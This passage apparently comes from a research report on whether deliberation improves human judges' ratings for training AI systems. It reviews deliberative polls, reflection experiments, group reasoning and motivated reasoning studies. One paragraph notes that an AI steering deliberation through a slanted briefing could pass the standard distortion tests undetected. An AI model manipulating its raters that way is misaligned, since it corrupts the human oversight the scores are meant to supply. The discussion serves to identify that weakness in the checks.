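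People who had discussed revenue sharing changed their views on it greatly, while those who had not yet discussed it didn't change at all. The effect on views about the airport was small. According to J-PAL's summary, *Disaggregating the Effects of Deliberation on Policy Attitudes in the United States*, the most popular local newspaper had run 74 articles on the airport in the previous year and had mentioned revenue sharing seven times. Across seven deliberative polls, opinions also changed less when participants already knew more (a correlation of −0.61).

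Every session included both small-group discussion and expert panels, so the experiment can't separate their effects. It also can't show how carefully people read the briefing at home.

Farrar and colleagues also looked at how easily people's rankings could be combined. Suppose a third of judges rank three answers A, B, C, a third rank them B, C, A, and a third rank them C, A, B. Then majorities prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A, and no single set of scores can match all three preferences. This problem can't arise if the options fit on a line, such as from least to most service at an airport, and each person likes options less the further they are from that person's favourite. Across thirteen issues in earlier polls, an index of how closely people's rankings fit this pattern rose after deliberation by an average of 0.101, out of a maximum of 1. Deliberation may therefore make judges' scores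 easier to combine even if they still disagree.

A larger test took place in Tanzania after the discovery of natural gas worth roughly fifteen times the country's annual GDP. In *Deliberative Democracy and the Resource Curse*, Sandefur, Birdsall and colleagues (2020) surveyed about 2,000 adults on what to do with the gas. They showed 702 of them a balanced video of about half an hour, then invited 401 of those viewers to two days of group discussions and expert sessions in Dar es Salaam, which 370 attended. The researchers interviewed people again by phone some weeks later.

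The video alone had no significant effect on any of the five opinions measured. The video plus deliberation raised support for selling the gas abroad and for spending the revenue on social services, each by about 0.3 standard deviations. It reduced support for handing out the money as cash by about the same amount, and slightly raised support for transparency. It did not change the strong preference for spending the money soon instead of saving it.

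The paper concludes that deliberation itself changed people's opinions. I think this is probably right, but people who spent two days with experts and other citizens also got far more time and information than people who watched half an hour of video. A fairer comparison would have had some people read for two days.

A developer also cannot conclude that text is harmless. In *The Long-lasting Effects of Newspaper Op-Eds on Public Opinion*, Coppock, Ekins and Kirby (2018) found that a single opinion piece moved readers by about half a point on a seven-point scale, and that the effect lasted at least a month. Opinion pieces argue for one side, unlike the balanced Tanzanian video, and an AI's answer to a philosophical question may be closer to an opinion piece.

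### Tests for distortion in small groups

Discussion could also change people's minds for bad reasons. They may conform to the group, push one another toward more extreme views, or defer to whoever is most confident. Luskin and colleagues looked for these effects in 21 deliberative polls, using 2,601 cases, each of one group discussing one issue.

All opinions are on a scale from 0 to 1. Let m₁ and m₂ be a group's average opinion before and after discussion, and let s₁ and s₂ be the standard deviations, which measure how spread out its members' opinions are.

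- **Homogenization** is s₁ − s₂. It is positive when members' opinions converge.
- **Polarization** is m₂ − m₁ for a group that started above 0.5 and m₁ − m₂ for one that started below. It is positive when the group moves towards the extreme it was already nearer.
- **Domination** is m₂ − m₁ if the group's advantaged members started above its average and m₁ − m₂ if they started below. It is positive when the group moves towards the opinion those members began with. The researchers counted men, the better educated and the better off as advantaged.

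All three averages were close to zero. Homogenization averaged 0.013, polarization −0.022, and domination between −0.015 and 0.008, depending on the kind of advantage. Opinions converged in 59.5% of cases, and groups polarized in 45.4%. The averages were small even though participants changed their opinions, moving by a mean of 0.203, or a fifth of the scale.

The researchers argue that participants mostly weighed the arguments, because social pressure would have made all three measures clearly positive. They attribute this partly to the random groups, the private questionnaires and the absence of a joint decision. Like-minded groups may well behave differently.

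These results are reassuring about the three distortions tested, but the tests would easily miss a slanted briefing, so an AI that steered the deliberation through the briefing could pass all three. Suppose four groups start with averages of 0.40, 0.45, 0.55 and 0.60, and a biased document moves every member of every group up by 0.10. The first two groups move away from their nearer extreme, so each scores −0.10 on polarization. The other two move toward theirs and score +0.10, so the average is zero. Homogenization is also zero, because everyone moved by the same amount. Domination averages zero too if the advantaged members started above the group average in two groups and below it in the other two.

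Facilitators may also distort the results. Sandefur and colleagues cite a 2006 study by Humphreys and colleagues, which found that discussion leaders largely drove the results of public meetings about oil money in São Tomé and Príncipe. In Tanzania, the researchers told facilitators to keep their opinions to themselves and assigned them to groups at random. Participants did not drift towards the views of the facilitator, men, particular social classes or the group's initial majority. This suggests that careful design can control the problem, at least with human facilitators who follow their instructions.

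### Opinion change and truth

Fishkin co-wrote the Dallas, New Haven and Tanzanian papers and the distortion tests. He also holds the trademark on the name "Deliberative Polling", and the trademark supports research at his Stanford centre. Most of the evidence here therefore comes from people with a stake in the method, though that doesn't make the findings wrong. Some work comes from outside the team. For example, *When Deliberation Produces Persuasion rather than Polarization* (Esterling, Fung and Lee, 2019) develops a way to measure persuasion in small groups and applies it to a large randomized experiment.

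Cheaper versions of the method may also lose some of its safeguards. Fishkin's lab has an online platform that uses an automated moderator and has handled up to 1,000 people in 104 groups. The moderator and whoever programs it become part of z. Bzdek reports that his Colorado newspapers plan to let readers try an online exercise combining deliberation with budget choices, but readers who choose to take part are not a random sample.

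A deeper limitation is that a deliberative poll measures how far opinions move, not whether they improve. Suppose a judge scores an answer 6 before deliberation and 8 after. The poll records the same change whether the answer deserves a 9, in which case deliberation cut her error from 3 points to 1, or a 5, in which case it raised her error from 1 point to 3.

Factual questions can partly test whether deliberation improves people's judgments. In Tanzania, deliberation raised scores on a quiz about the gas discovery by more than 0.3 standard deviations. Comparing citizens' views with expert opinion is another partial test, and the results are mixed. Deliberation moved citizens towards economists' advice to export the gas, but not towards the traditional advice to save most of the revenue. It also brought them closer to Tanzania's policy elite in opposing cash payments, but this may be weak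 evidence of better judgment, since some of that elite would control the money if the public didn't get it.

Philosophical questions mostly lack even these checks, and deliberation may affect opinions on them differently. Much of the change in opinion in Dallas seems to have come from learning about costs, taxes and crime. Someone deciding whether a painless death harms a pig will eventually run out of relevant facts and still have to decide. However, opinions in New Haven changed most on the issue people had hardly considered. Most people have thought about whether to eat meat, but far fewer have asked whether an animal loses anything by dying early. A weekend of discussion might change their views on early death a great deal while barely changing their views on eating meat.

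## Laboratory experiments on reflection and group discussion

Laboratory experiments can isolate parts of deliberation that a deliberative poll combines, such as time to think and group discussion. Some use problems with a known answer, so researchers can tell whether people's judgments improved or merely changed. The main drawback is that most of these experiments last minutes, while deliberation under the training proposal would last days or weeks.

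### A second look at thought experiments

Philosophers often test a theory against what people would say about a short imagined case. Experimental philosophers, who put these cases to the public, have found that the answers vary with things that should be irrelevant, such as the order in which people read the cases. One defence of the traditional method is that only careful judgments count, and people filling in a survey don't give them. This defence assumes that reflection changes people's answers and improves them. Anyone who trains on D instead of F relies on the same assumption.

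Kneer, Colaço and colleagues (2021), in *On Second Thought*, tested the assumption with four cases on which philosophers largely agree and the public doesn't:

- Wanda reads the time off a station clock that stopped days ago but happens to be right. Philosophers mostly deny that she knows the time, while many other people say she does.
- Kate has studied for a history exam, goes blank, and settles on the correct year of Queen Elizabeth's death without much conviction. Most philosophers hold that she can't know the year unless she also believes it.
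- A studio head adopts a profitable policy after hearing that it will make his films better (or, in another version, worse), which he says he doesn't care about. People are readier to say he knew about the effect when the films get worse. Few if any philosophers think that should matter.
- John has learned that a man called Gödel proved a theorem, but Gödel actually took the credit for his friend Schmidt's work. Nearly all philosophers think that John's word "Gödel" still refers to Gödel and not to Schmidt.

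The researchers ran five online experiments with about 1,800 people. The control groups read a case and answered. Other participants had to wait 40 to 60 seconds and think about variations of the case, or expected double pay for a correct answer, or knew they would have to explain their answers, or solved a mathematical puzzle first.

The researchers count two changes in people's answers across 18 comparisons with a control group. Both were in the Wanda case, and both times people moved away from the philosophers' answer. Only the effect of extra pay was statistically significant on its own (p = 0.004), and even that may be due to chance. If none of the treatments had any effect and the comparisons were independent, at least one result that strong would appear in 18 comparisons about 7% of the time. In an earlier experiment on the same case, extra pay had seemed to push people slightly towards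 the philosophers' answer.

People who chose to take longer answered no differently from people who answered quickly, and a preference for analytical thinking made no consistent difference either. The experiments could have missed small effects, but small effects would not bring participants' answers into line with philosophers'. In Kate's case, for example, more than 80% of the control group said she knew the date, but only about 30% said she believed it.

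These experiments did little to encourage reflection. Double pay meant an extra 20 to 50 cents, and participants received no new arguments. The philosopher Antti Kauppinen, whom Kneer and colleagues quote, thinks one can learn someone's considered view only by talking with them, varying the example and drawing out what their answer implies. The experiments don't rule this out, and such conversation is closer to the deliberation the training proposal calls for. But given the results, a developer probably can't turn F into D just by putting a one-minute timer on the rating page.

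Extra thought does help with some tasks. In *Intuitive and deliberate decisions can be accounted for by the same cognitive process model*, Forst and Glöckner (2026) had 128 people make 60 choices between two stocks, using forecasts from four experts whose past accuracy they could see. Half the participants were told to decide quickly and half to take their time. The slower group's choices matched the rational answer more often, although both groups seemed to combine the forecasts in the same way. Everything needed for the right choice was on the screen, so participants who took more time could catch their mistakes. Someone who thinks again about the case of Wanda and her clock has no comparable information to check their answer against.

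### Does reflection favour one moral theory?

Some psychologists have predicted that reflection makes people's moral judgments more utilitarian. According to the dual-process theory associated with Joshua Greene, quick emotional reactions lead people to refuse to harm one person to save several, while deliberate reasoning leads them to the utilitarian judgment that the harm is acceptable. If the theory is right, training on D would make an AI more utilitarian than training on F, and a developer would want to know whether that was an improvement or just a side effect of the method.

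Paxton, Ungar and Greene (2012), in *Reflection and Reasoning in Moral Judgment*, reported two experiments supporting a role for reflection in moral judgment. In the first, people who had just worked through three short puzzles with tempting wrong answers gave more utilitarian verdicts. In the second, people read about consensual incest between adult siblings, along with a strong or a weak argument that it was acceptable. The strong argument persuaded people more than the weak one, but only when they had time to think. Sykora, in *Reflektování a usuzování v morálním rozhodování*, reports that the original sample was 142 people from Harvard's study pool.

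The second result did not replicate in two larger experiments. It would have been almost ideal for the training proposal, because it suggests that time helps people tell good moral arguments from bad ones. *Reflection and Reasoning in Moral Judgment: Two Preregistered Replications* (2022) describes the experiments, which gave Czech students (347 in the first and 717 in the second) either no extra time or two minutes to think. In the first, neither the strength of the argument nor the extra time made a difference. In the second, the strong argument had a very small effect, which was no larger for students who had the extra time.

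FORRT's page on *Reflection and Reasoning in Moral Judgment*, part of an online atlas of replications, lists two more failed attempts to reproduce the 2012 findings. The first result also failed to replicate in one of them, where people who saw the puzzles first gave no more utilitarian verdicts than the other participants.

Other researchers have tried to increase people's capacity to reason, or to reduce it, for example by rushing them or making them remember something. *Reasoning Supports Utilitarian Resolutions to Moral Dilemmas Across Diverse Measures* (Patil, Zucchelli and colleagues, 2020) lists twelve papers in which this had the effect the theory predicts and ten in which it didn't. *Intuition and Moral Decision-Making* reports a particularly large test. The 543 people under time pressure gave utilitarian verdicts 48.6% of the time, compared with 45.3% for the 559 who had to wait.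 The difference was not significant, and the theory predicts the opposite: fewer utilitarian verdicts under time pressure.

Patil and colleagues took another approach and compared people who reason more, or better, with people who reason less. One complication is that someone may accept harming one person to save five because she has weighed the numbers, or because harming people doesn't bother her much. The researchers separated the two in several of their studies with a method called process dissociation. It uses some dilemmas in which the harm does more bad than good and others in which it does more good than bad. Let c be the probability that a person decides by weighing costs and benefits, and h the probability that, when she doesn't, aversion to harm makes her reject the act. She then rejects harm at these rates:

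r₁ = c + (1 − c)h, when the harm does more bad than good

r₂ = (1 − c)h, when the harm does more good than bad

It follows that c = r₁ − r₂ and h = r₂ / (1 − c). Suppose one person rejects harm in 90% of the first kind of dilemma and 50% of the second. Her c is 0.4 and her h is about 0.83. Another person rejects harm in 60% and 50%, so his c is 0.1 and his h is about 0.56. Both would score the same, 50%, on a survey that used only the second kind of dilemma.

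Across eight studies with 4,204 people, those who reasoned better or were more willing to reason were more inclined to weigh costs and benefits, but no less averse to harm. This is decent evidence about which people give utilitarian verdicts. It is much weaker evidence about what happens when one person goes from F to D, because the studies compare different people rather than the same people before and after reflection. A developer who selected judges for reasoning ability might get more utilitarian scores without any deliberation.

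*Reflective reasoning enhances norm sensitivity in moral dilemmas* (Kara-Yakoubian, 2025) describes a more recent study that further complicates the theory. Thinking about the reasons for their choices made people more sensitive to moral norms but not to consequences. So there is little sign that a few minutes of reflection reliably favours either side of this dispute, or that it changes verdicts at all.

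Verdicts are also fairly stable in research on moral dumbfounding, in which people keep a moral judgment after failing to support it with reasons. *Just wrong?* compares first and revised verdicts on several scenarios in non-Western samples. In 12 of 13 comparisons, the share of people who called the act wrong changed by less than five percentage points. In the other, it fell from 30% to 19%. Some changes in opposite directions may have cancelled out, but these figures give no sign that many people reconsidered.

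### An hour on the ethics of eating meat

Most of those participants had extra time but few new reasons. University students who got both changed their minds more, and they were considering the same subject as this report's running example.

Schwitzgebel, Cokelet and Singer (2020), in *Do Ethics Classes Influence Student Behavior?*, divided 1,332 students in four large philosophy courses into two groups. One group read a ten-page article arguing that it is wrong to eat meat and discussed it for 50 minutes with a teaching assistant. These students could also watch an 11-minute film with footage from factory farms. The other group did similar work on charitable giving. About a week later, 43% of the first group agreed that eating factory-farmed meat is unethical, compared with 29% of the second.

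Opinions on a questionnaire are easy to change, so the researchers also obtained 13,642 receipts from campus restaurants. Among purchases large enough to be a meal, the share containing meat fell from 52% to 45% in the meat group and stayed at 52% in the charity group. Brad Cokelet and Peter Singer, an advocate of vegetarianism, had expected this result. Eric Schwitzgebel had expected no detectable change, partly because philosophy professors disapprove of meat more often than other professors do but report eating about as much of it.

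It wasn't clear whether the argument caused the change, because many students had also watched at least part of the film and every teaching assistant in the meat group was a vegetarian. The same three researchers therefore ran a second version with 730 students, reported in *Students Eat Less Meat After Studying Meat Ethics* (2023). They showed the film to only about half of the students, and the teaching assistants had varied diets. Agreement that eating factory-farmed meat is unethical rose from 37% to 54%, or by about 0.4 standard deviations on the underlying scale. The film had no detectable effect on students' opinions. Meat fell from 51% to 42% of larger purchases, though the researchers had receipts for only 113 of the students.

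The discussion leader may have mattered more than the film. Afterwards, students whose teaching assistant was openly vegetarian scored 0.51 points higher on a seven-point scale of opposition to meat than students whose teaching assistant openly ate it. This gap was about as large as the shift in the class as a whole. Part of the gap probably existed beforehand, and students whose teaching assistant openly ate meat also became more opposed to it. Still, a developer who varies only the reading material would be ignoring a large part of z.

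Classmates may also have influenced one another. At the end of the session, students could anonymously pledge to avoid factory-farmed meat for 24 hours. In one class 5% signed, and in another 79% did. One teaching assistant recalled a student standing up to announce that they would pledge, which seemed to encourage the others.

An hour of instruction therefore moved people much more than a minute of silent thought. But the required reading, much like a slanted briefing paper, argued for only one side, and the students heard the other side only from their teaching assistants and each other. The researchers chose the topic partly because most philosophers who write about it agree that people should eat less factory-farmed meat, so they can call the change an improvement if those philosophers are right. Without some such standard, the data would be equally consistent with improved judgment and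 successful persuasion.

The change may also fade. Schwitzgebel and colleagues describe a similar experiment by Jalil and colleagues, in which economics students heard about the climate and health effects of meat. Meat fell from about 58% to 54% of their purchases but returned to roughly its old level by the end of the academic year.

### Groups that find the right answer

A student who hears a classmate's argument gets a reason she hadn't thought of, which a timer can't supply. Research on puzzles shows how valuable such reasons can be.

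Trouche, Sander and Mercier (2014) used this problem in *Arguments, More Than Confidence, Explain the Good Performance of Reasoning Groups*. Paul is looking at Linda, and Linda is looking at Patrick. Paul is married and Patrick is not. Is a married person looking at an unmarried person? The answer is yes, because if Linda is married, she is looking at Patrick, who is unmarried, and if she is unmarried, Paul is looking at her. Most people reply that nobody can tell, because they don't know whether Linda is married.

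In one experiment, 98 Swiss students tackled the problem alone and then in groups of three to five. Among the 87 students the researchers analysed, 22% solved it alone and 63% gave the right answer after discussion. Eleven groups included someone who had already solved it, and all eleven adopted the correct answer. In five of them, one person had to persuade an otherwise unanimously wrong group. Three other groups found the answer although no member had solved it alone.

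Psychologists call this pattern "truth wins". If each person has a probability p of solving the problem, and one solver is enough, a group of n people succeeds with probability

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

With p = 0.22 and n = 4, the chance that a group contains at least one solver is 63%. The match with the experiment is partly luck, because fewer groups than expected contained a solver and three groups succeeded without one. Under majority voting, at least three of the four people would have to be right, and the chance of that is less than 4%. Collecting more quick ratings and taking the majority would therefore make a shared mistake more certain, while letting the same people talk would usually correct it.

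To test whether the solvers had prevailed because they sounded sure of themselves, the researchers gave other people a written argument against their own answer, with no hint of how confident its author was. Of 166 people who had made the usual mistake, 39% switched to the right answer, and nearly all of those could explain why it was right. None of the 19 who had solved the problem switched to the wrong answer. People who were very confident in the wrong answer were just as likely to change their minds as those who were less confident.

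The researchers then changed the question so that its answer could not be determined, and presented the same arguments, including the one that no longer worked. That argument persuaded only one of the 26 people who had the right answer. The others were apparently following the logic and not just responding to an argument that sounded clever.

Groups do sometimes adopt a more confident member's answer even when it is wrong. Trouche and colleagues cite a 1997 study by Zarnoth and Sniezek in which pairs of people solved easy mathematical problems. When the more confident partner was right, all 24 pairs adopted their answer. When the more confident partner was wrong, 7 of 12 pairs still did. In another study, people who were alone in having the right answer often kept quiet if they weren't sure of it. One possible explanation is that some people with the right answer had guessed it, and so had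 no good argument to offer. Developers still have reason to be wary of this effect, since a language model can sound confident about anything.

People also need to exchange reasons, not just conclusions. Claidière, Trouche and Mercier, in *Argumentation and the Diffusion of Counter-Intuitive Beliefs*, found that a surprising but correct answer spread through large groups when members could argue about it, but spread little or not at all when they could only show each other their answers. Showing judges each other's scores for an AI's answer is therefore a poor substitute for discussion.

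### Groups without a demonstrable answer

Schkade, Sunstein and Hastie (2007), in *What Happened on Deliberation Day?*, brought together 63 people from two Colorado cities to discuss global warming, affirmative action and civil unions for same-sex couples. People from mostly liberal Boulder and people from mostly conservative Colorado Springs met in separate groups. The liberals became more liberal on all three issues, and the conservatives became more conservative. Opinions within each group also became more alike.

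The two cities can't both have been moving towards the truth on the same question. Each group heard mainly arguments that its members already favoured, so talking gave them more reasons for the same conclusion. The experiment had only 63 participants, but it illustrates how deliberation would widen the gap between two developers' AIs if one developer's judges were all monks and the other's were all ranchers. Fishkin's mixed, moderated groups showed no tendency to polarise on average.

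Juries are closer to the training proposal because they have to turn a moral judgment into a number. *Deliberating About Dollars* (Schkade, Sunstein and Kahneman, 2000) studied more than 500 mock juries, with over 3,000 members in total, who decided how severely to punish wrongdoing. On a rating scale, discussion raised ratings that were already high and lowered those that were already low. When juries set dollar awards, they systematically awarded more than their median member had favoured beforehand. The paper attributes this to a "rhetorical asymmetry", in which people find it easier to argue for a higher award than for a lower one.

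Discussion also made the dollar awards more erratic. Developers therefore can't count on deliberation to remove noise, and a reward model can't learn to predict a score that varies unpredictably from one group to the next. The finding also suggests using a bounded scale with clear labels, because a jury that agrees someone behaved outrageously may still not know whether that means one million dollars or ten.

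Groups sometimes converge on moral questions. In *Reaching Consensus in Polarized Moral Debates* (2019), Navajas and colleagues had several thousand people at live events in two countries judge controversial acts and then discuss them in groups of three. The groups that reached agreement often included one member who confidently held a moderate view and others who held extreme views with little confidence. The confident moderates had the most influence on the group's verdict.

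Compromise is a good way to settle a disagreement, but in the puzzle groups that succeeded, the students who had solved the puzzle didn't compromise. If one judge gives an answer 8 out of 10 and another gives it 4, a skilful mediator may get both to accept 6. A developer who sees only the agreed score can't tell whether the answer deserves a 6 or the second judge noticed a fatal flaw that the compromise conceals.

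### How much of philosophy is like the puzzle?

Discussion helps most when people can recognize a correct argument once someone shows it to them. The psychologists Patrick Laughlin and Alan Ellis set out four conditions for this in 1986. The group must agree on a system of rules, such as arithmetic or logic, and have enough information to find the solution. The members who are wrong must be able to recognize the solution when they see it, and the member who is right must have the ability, motivation and time to demonstrate it.

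Parts of philosophy meet these conditions. In the eating-animals example, once one judge notices what the evasive answer left out, the others can reread the answer and see the gap. Similarly, one careful judge can find invalid inferences, contradictions, ambiguous terms, factual mistakes and many counterexamples, and show them to the others.

But the group may then disagree about what to do with it. A farmer can accept that the argument "the animal owes its life to the farm" would also excuse killing people bred for the purpose, but reply that humans have a special status, or that a pig has no plans that death would frustrate. Nobody can demonstrate how much that difference should matter the way they can demonstrate the answer to the Linda problem. Laughlin and Ellis's first condition fails here because the judges no longer share a system that settles the question.

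This can happen even with puzzles. One of the Swiss groups included a student who had solved the problem, yet the group rejected the standard answer. Its members argued that "married" and "not married" might not cover everybody, since it was unclear where widowers and people in civil unions belonged. The researchers thought this was defensible and left the group out of their analysis. The students had understood the logic but disputed a premise, as philosophers often do.

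A second difficulty is that the puzzle's solution takes two sentences to explain, whereas a philosophical argument may take days to follow, and any flaw in it may take longer to find. Short experiments can't show whether people would eventually recognize a sound argument. Two extra minutes didn't help the Czech students, but that is weak evidence about what two weeks would do. More time won't help, though, if the question has no answer that people could recognize.

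A developer could try to find out which kind of question she has by watching how people change their minds. In the puzzle experiments, people moved from the wrong answer to the right one and almost never the other way. A similar imbalance on a philosophical question would be encouraging, especially if a lone dissenter often persuaded an otherwise unanimous group. It wouldn't be conclusive, because the juries also moved mostly in one direction. They moved towards higher awards because those were easier to argue for, which doesn't show that the higher awards were correct.

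For a stronger test, the developer could take an AI's argument, change one step so that it no longer supports the conclusion, and give the two versions to different groups. If the flawed version persuades just as many people, discussion isn't helping them tell good reasoning from bad. If it persuades far fewer, discussion is helping them detect at least that kind of error, as it helped with the puzzle. The developer doesn't need to know the answer to the original question, because she introduced the flaw herself.

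The test would not cover disagreements about values, and forcing a consensus on those could do harm. It may be better to have the group discuss only whether an answer contains errors, and then collect scores privately, as deliberative polls do. The choice of group members would still matter. *Reasoning and Argumentation*, in the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, concludes that discussion improves performance when members share an incentive to get things right but disagree about something. The Colorado groups lacked the disagreement. A vegan and a farmer would disagree, but each might care more about winning than about finding the answer's errors.

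## Studies of motivated reasoning in reflective people

Motivated reasoning means evaluating evidence or arguments in a way that favours a conclusion one wants to hold. A farmer who looks for errors only in answers that criticize farming is doing this, even if those answers do contain many errors. Some psychologists have argued that good reasoners are especially prone to it because they are better at finding reasons for what they already believe. If so, recruiting reflective judges or giving judges more time to reflect could make their scores more biased.

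Dan Kahan, a law professor at Yale, explains the idea in terms of incentives. One person's mistaken belief about climate change has almost no effect on the climate, but she can lose her friends' trust and even her job if she holds a belief they consider disloyal. She can therefore benefit from holding her group's view, and skill at reasoning gives her more ways to defend it. A livestock farmer who concludes that killing pigs is wrong faces a similar risk. Private scoring would reduce that risk, but the farmer would still depend on raising pigs for a living.

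### The cognitive reflection test

Much of the evidence relies on the cognitive reflection test, a short quiz that measures whether people check an answer that comes easily to mind. In one item, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, the bat costs $1.00 more than the ball, and people have to work out the price of the ball. Most people think of 10 cents, but then the bat would cost $1.10 and the pair $1.20. The ball actually costs 5 cents and the bat $1.05.

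Kahan (2013), in *Ideology, motivated reasoning, and cognitive reflection*, gave the Cognitive Reflection Test to 1,750 American adults. The average score was 0.65 out of 3, and 13% solved the bat-and-ball item. Conservatives and liberals did equally well, which is evidence against the theory that conservatives are less reflective.

Kahan then asked people whether the test they had just taken was a good measure of open-mindedness. Some had read that people who accept climate change score higher on it, and others had read that climate sceptics do. People were more likely to call the test valid if they had read that their own side scored higher. This tendency was strongest among those with the highest scores, who had apparently used their reflectiveness to defend their group.

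### One table, two topics

The best-known experiment replaced this matter of opinion with a question that has a right answer. Kahan, Peters and colleagues (2017), in *Motivated numeracy and enlightened self-government*, first measured the numeracy of 1,111 American adults, meaning their ability and willingness to reason with numbers. They then showed some of them the results of an invented trial of a skin cream:

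| | Rash got better | Rash got worse |
|---|---|---|
| Used the cream | 223 | 75 |
| Did not use it | 107 | 21 |

Participants had to say whether people who used the cream were more likely to get better or worse than people who didn't. The groups differed in size, so they had to compare rates. About 75% of users improved (223 of 298), compared with about 84% of non-users (107 of 128), so the cream did harm. Participants could wrongly conclude that it worked if they noticed only that more users got better than got worse (223 against 75), or that more users than non-users got better (223 against 107).

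Other participants saw the same four numbers as data on crime in cities that had or hadn't banned carrying concealed handguns. For each topic, the researchers also swapped the column headings for half the participants, which reversed the right answer. The arithmetic was equally hard in every version, so its difficulty couldn't explain a gap in accuracy between political groups.

Numerate people did better on the skin cream problem, but on the gun problem they did better mainly when the right answer suited their politics. Among less numerate people, those who would welcome the right answer were about 25 percentage points more likely to find it than those who would not. Among highly numerate people the gap was about 45 points, so the interaction between numeracy and politics was about 20 points.

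Kahan and colleagues think numerate people used their skill selectively. Someone who likes the answer a shortcut gives can stop there, while someone who dislikes it has a reason to work out the percentages. A judge who eats meat might similarly accept the evasive answer about farming but search the careful one for mistakes, which would bias her scores even if every mistake she reported were real.

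### Attempts to replicate the result

Ballarini and Sloman reported in 2017 that they could not reproduce the effect, and a guest post on Kahan's website, the Cultural Cognition Project (2017), discussed whether their study was a convincing replication. The original researchers argued that small convenience samples could miss the effect because detecting it requires a sample that represents the American public.

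Stagnaro, Tappin and Rand (2023) set out to answer that objection in *No association between numerical ability and politically motivated reasoning in a large US probability sample*. They recruited 2,355 people from a panel that draws its members at random from American households. One of the original researchers had already agreed that the panel was representative enough. Everyone read the same numbers, presented as data on gun control, health care, illegal immigration, police accountability or taxes.

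People showed political bias. They were 9.3 percentage points more likely to answer correctly when the answer suited their politics. But numeracy improved accuracy by almost the same amount whether or not the answer suited them (coefficients of 0.111 and 0.110). On gun control, the original topic, the political gap was smaller among more numerate people, at 2 points compared with 19 among those with below-average numeracy, although this difference could be due to chance (p = 0.089).

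Other results are inconsistent. Stagnaro and colleagues count one earlier independent success, in Australia, along with six failures and three mixed results. They class Persson and colleagues' *A preregistered replication of motivated numeracy* (2021) as mixed, while the philosophy paper *Where is the Motivation in Motivated Numeracy?* lists it as a failure. Since careful readers classify this replication differently, it isn't strong support for either side. *COVID-19 and Politically Motivated Reasoning* (2022) describes a version with 1,114 people in which Democrats and Republicans read tables about masks, vaccines and lockdowns equally well, so even a heated topic doesn't always produce the basic bias.

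Yu and Opfer (2024), in *Cognitive support for political partisans' understanding of policy data*, tested 1,000 adults and found motivated numeracy when they grouped people by prior attitude to the issue, but not when they grouped them by political identity. This difference matters because an attitude may reflect what someone thinks the evidence shows as well as which side they are on.

### Bias or different prior beliefs?

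Two people with different beliefs can evaluate the same study differently even if neither cares how it turns out. Suppose two judges, Ann and Ben, read a study reporting that pigs plan for the next day. Ann already thinks this is 80% likely, and Ben thinks it is 20% likely. They agree that half of such studies are good and half are poor, that a good study gets the right result 90% of the time, and that a poor one gets it 50% of the time.

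Let p be a judge's prior probability that pigs make such plans. A good study would report that they do with probability

r = 0.9p + 0.1(1 − p)

A poor study would report it with probability 0.5. By Bayes' theorem, the probability that this study is good is

r / (r + 0.5)

For Ann, r is 0.74, so she should think the study 60% likely to be good. For Ben, r is 0.26, so he should think it 34% likely. If the study had reported the opposite result by the same method, their ratings would have been reversed. An experimenter who randomly assigned the two results would find that people rate the same method higher when its result supports their side. Ann and Ben have only used their existing beliefs to judge how far to trust a source, but the pattern in their ratings looks exactly like motivated reasoning.

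Tappin, Pennycook and Rand (2020), in *Thinking clearly about causal inferences of politically motivated reasoning*, argue that this problem undermines the standard experiments, because switching a study's conclusion changes how plausible it is as well as how welcome. Kahan's 2013 experiment is open to this objection, since someone who thinks the evidence for climate change is overwhelming has an honest reason to doubt a test on which sceptics score as more open-minded.

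The handgun table is a better test because people have to say what the numbers show, not whether they believe them. But a person who isn't sure of her arithmetic might still reasonably rely on what she expects a real study to find. Stagnaro and colleagues therefore also measured people's beliefs about the policy. In a model that included both politics and beliefs, people were 8.1 points more accurate when the answer suited their politics and a further 6.1 points when it matched their beliefs. So prior beliefs probably explain part of the bias but not all of it, unless the survey measured them too crudely.

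A cleaner test is to measure how far people like Ann and Ben change their minds. Someone who can't tell whether this study is good should think the reported result has a probability of 0.7 if pigs do make such plans and 0.3 if they don't. Both judges should then multiply their odds by 7/3, which takes Ann from 80% to 90% and Ben from 20% to 37%. Although they rate the study differently, both move towards its conclusion. A biased judge would move too little when the result was unwelcome.

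The same three researchers used a test of this kind in *Bayesian or biased?* (2020). They gave people clues of known reliability about disputed political questions and compared their new beliefs with the ones Bayes' theorem prescribed. People who did well on the cognitive reflection test ended up closer to the prescribed beliefs, and there was little sign that they deviated more in their own side's favour than others did.

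### Telling true news from false

In another group of studies, people sorted true headlines from false ones. Gordon Pennycook and David Rand found that people who score well on the cognitive reflection test sort them better, whether or not the headlines fit their beliefs, according to the survey article *Distractions, analytical thinking and falling for fake news*. On this evidence, people fall for false news because they think too little, rather than because they rationalize cleverly.

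Accuracy can hide bias, however, so newer studies use signal detection theory to separate the two. Let H be the share of true headlines someone accepts, let FA be the share of false ones, and let z convert each share to a position on the normal curve. Then

discrimination = z(H) − z(FA)

threshold = −½ [z(H) + z(FA)]

Suppose a Democrat accepts 80% of true and 40% of false headlines that favour Democrats, but 60% of true and 20% of false headlines that favour Republicans. Her discrimination, or ability to tell true headlines from false ones, is about 1.1 for both kinds. But her threshold for accepting a headline is −0.29 for her own side and +0.29 for the other, so she accepts headlines that favour her side more readily.

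Sultan, Tump and colleagues (2024), in *Susceptibility to online misinformation*, pooled the raw data from 31 American experiments, covering 11,561 people and 256,337 judgments. Reflective people were much better at telling true news from false (a coefficient of 0.66). Participants tended to favour news that suited their party (0.29), and reflective people did so somewhat more (0.16, with a 95% interval from 0.09 to 0.24). This last result is the best evidence that Kahan was at least partly right, but the researchers advise caution because the effect is small. They also note that some of the partisan tendency may be due to familiarity, since people see more news that suits their party.

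More recent studies mostly find an even weaker link between reflection and political bias. In *Who Falls for Misinformation and Why?* (2025), Hubeny, Nahon and colleagues ran one study on political news and another on claims about COVID-19 vaccines. In both, people who scored higher on cognitive reflection were better at telling true claims from false ones (correlations of 0.30 and 0.32). The correlations between cognitive reflection and favouring one's own side were 0.11 and −0.12, neither significant. In *Mind over bias* (2026), Borghi, Tappin and colleagues had 504 people in Britain rate news messages and concluded that any link between reflection and political bias is probably small. On political topics, they think reflection is more likely to go with less bias than with more.

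Stolp, Finn and colleagues (2026) measured political knowledge instead of reflection in *Ideologically biased evaluation of evidence*. Among 1,359 Germans, those who knew more about politics were slightly more biased when judging claims about climate and migration (a correlation of 0.15), while education was almost uncorrelated with bias (0.01).

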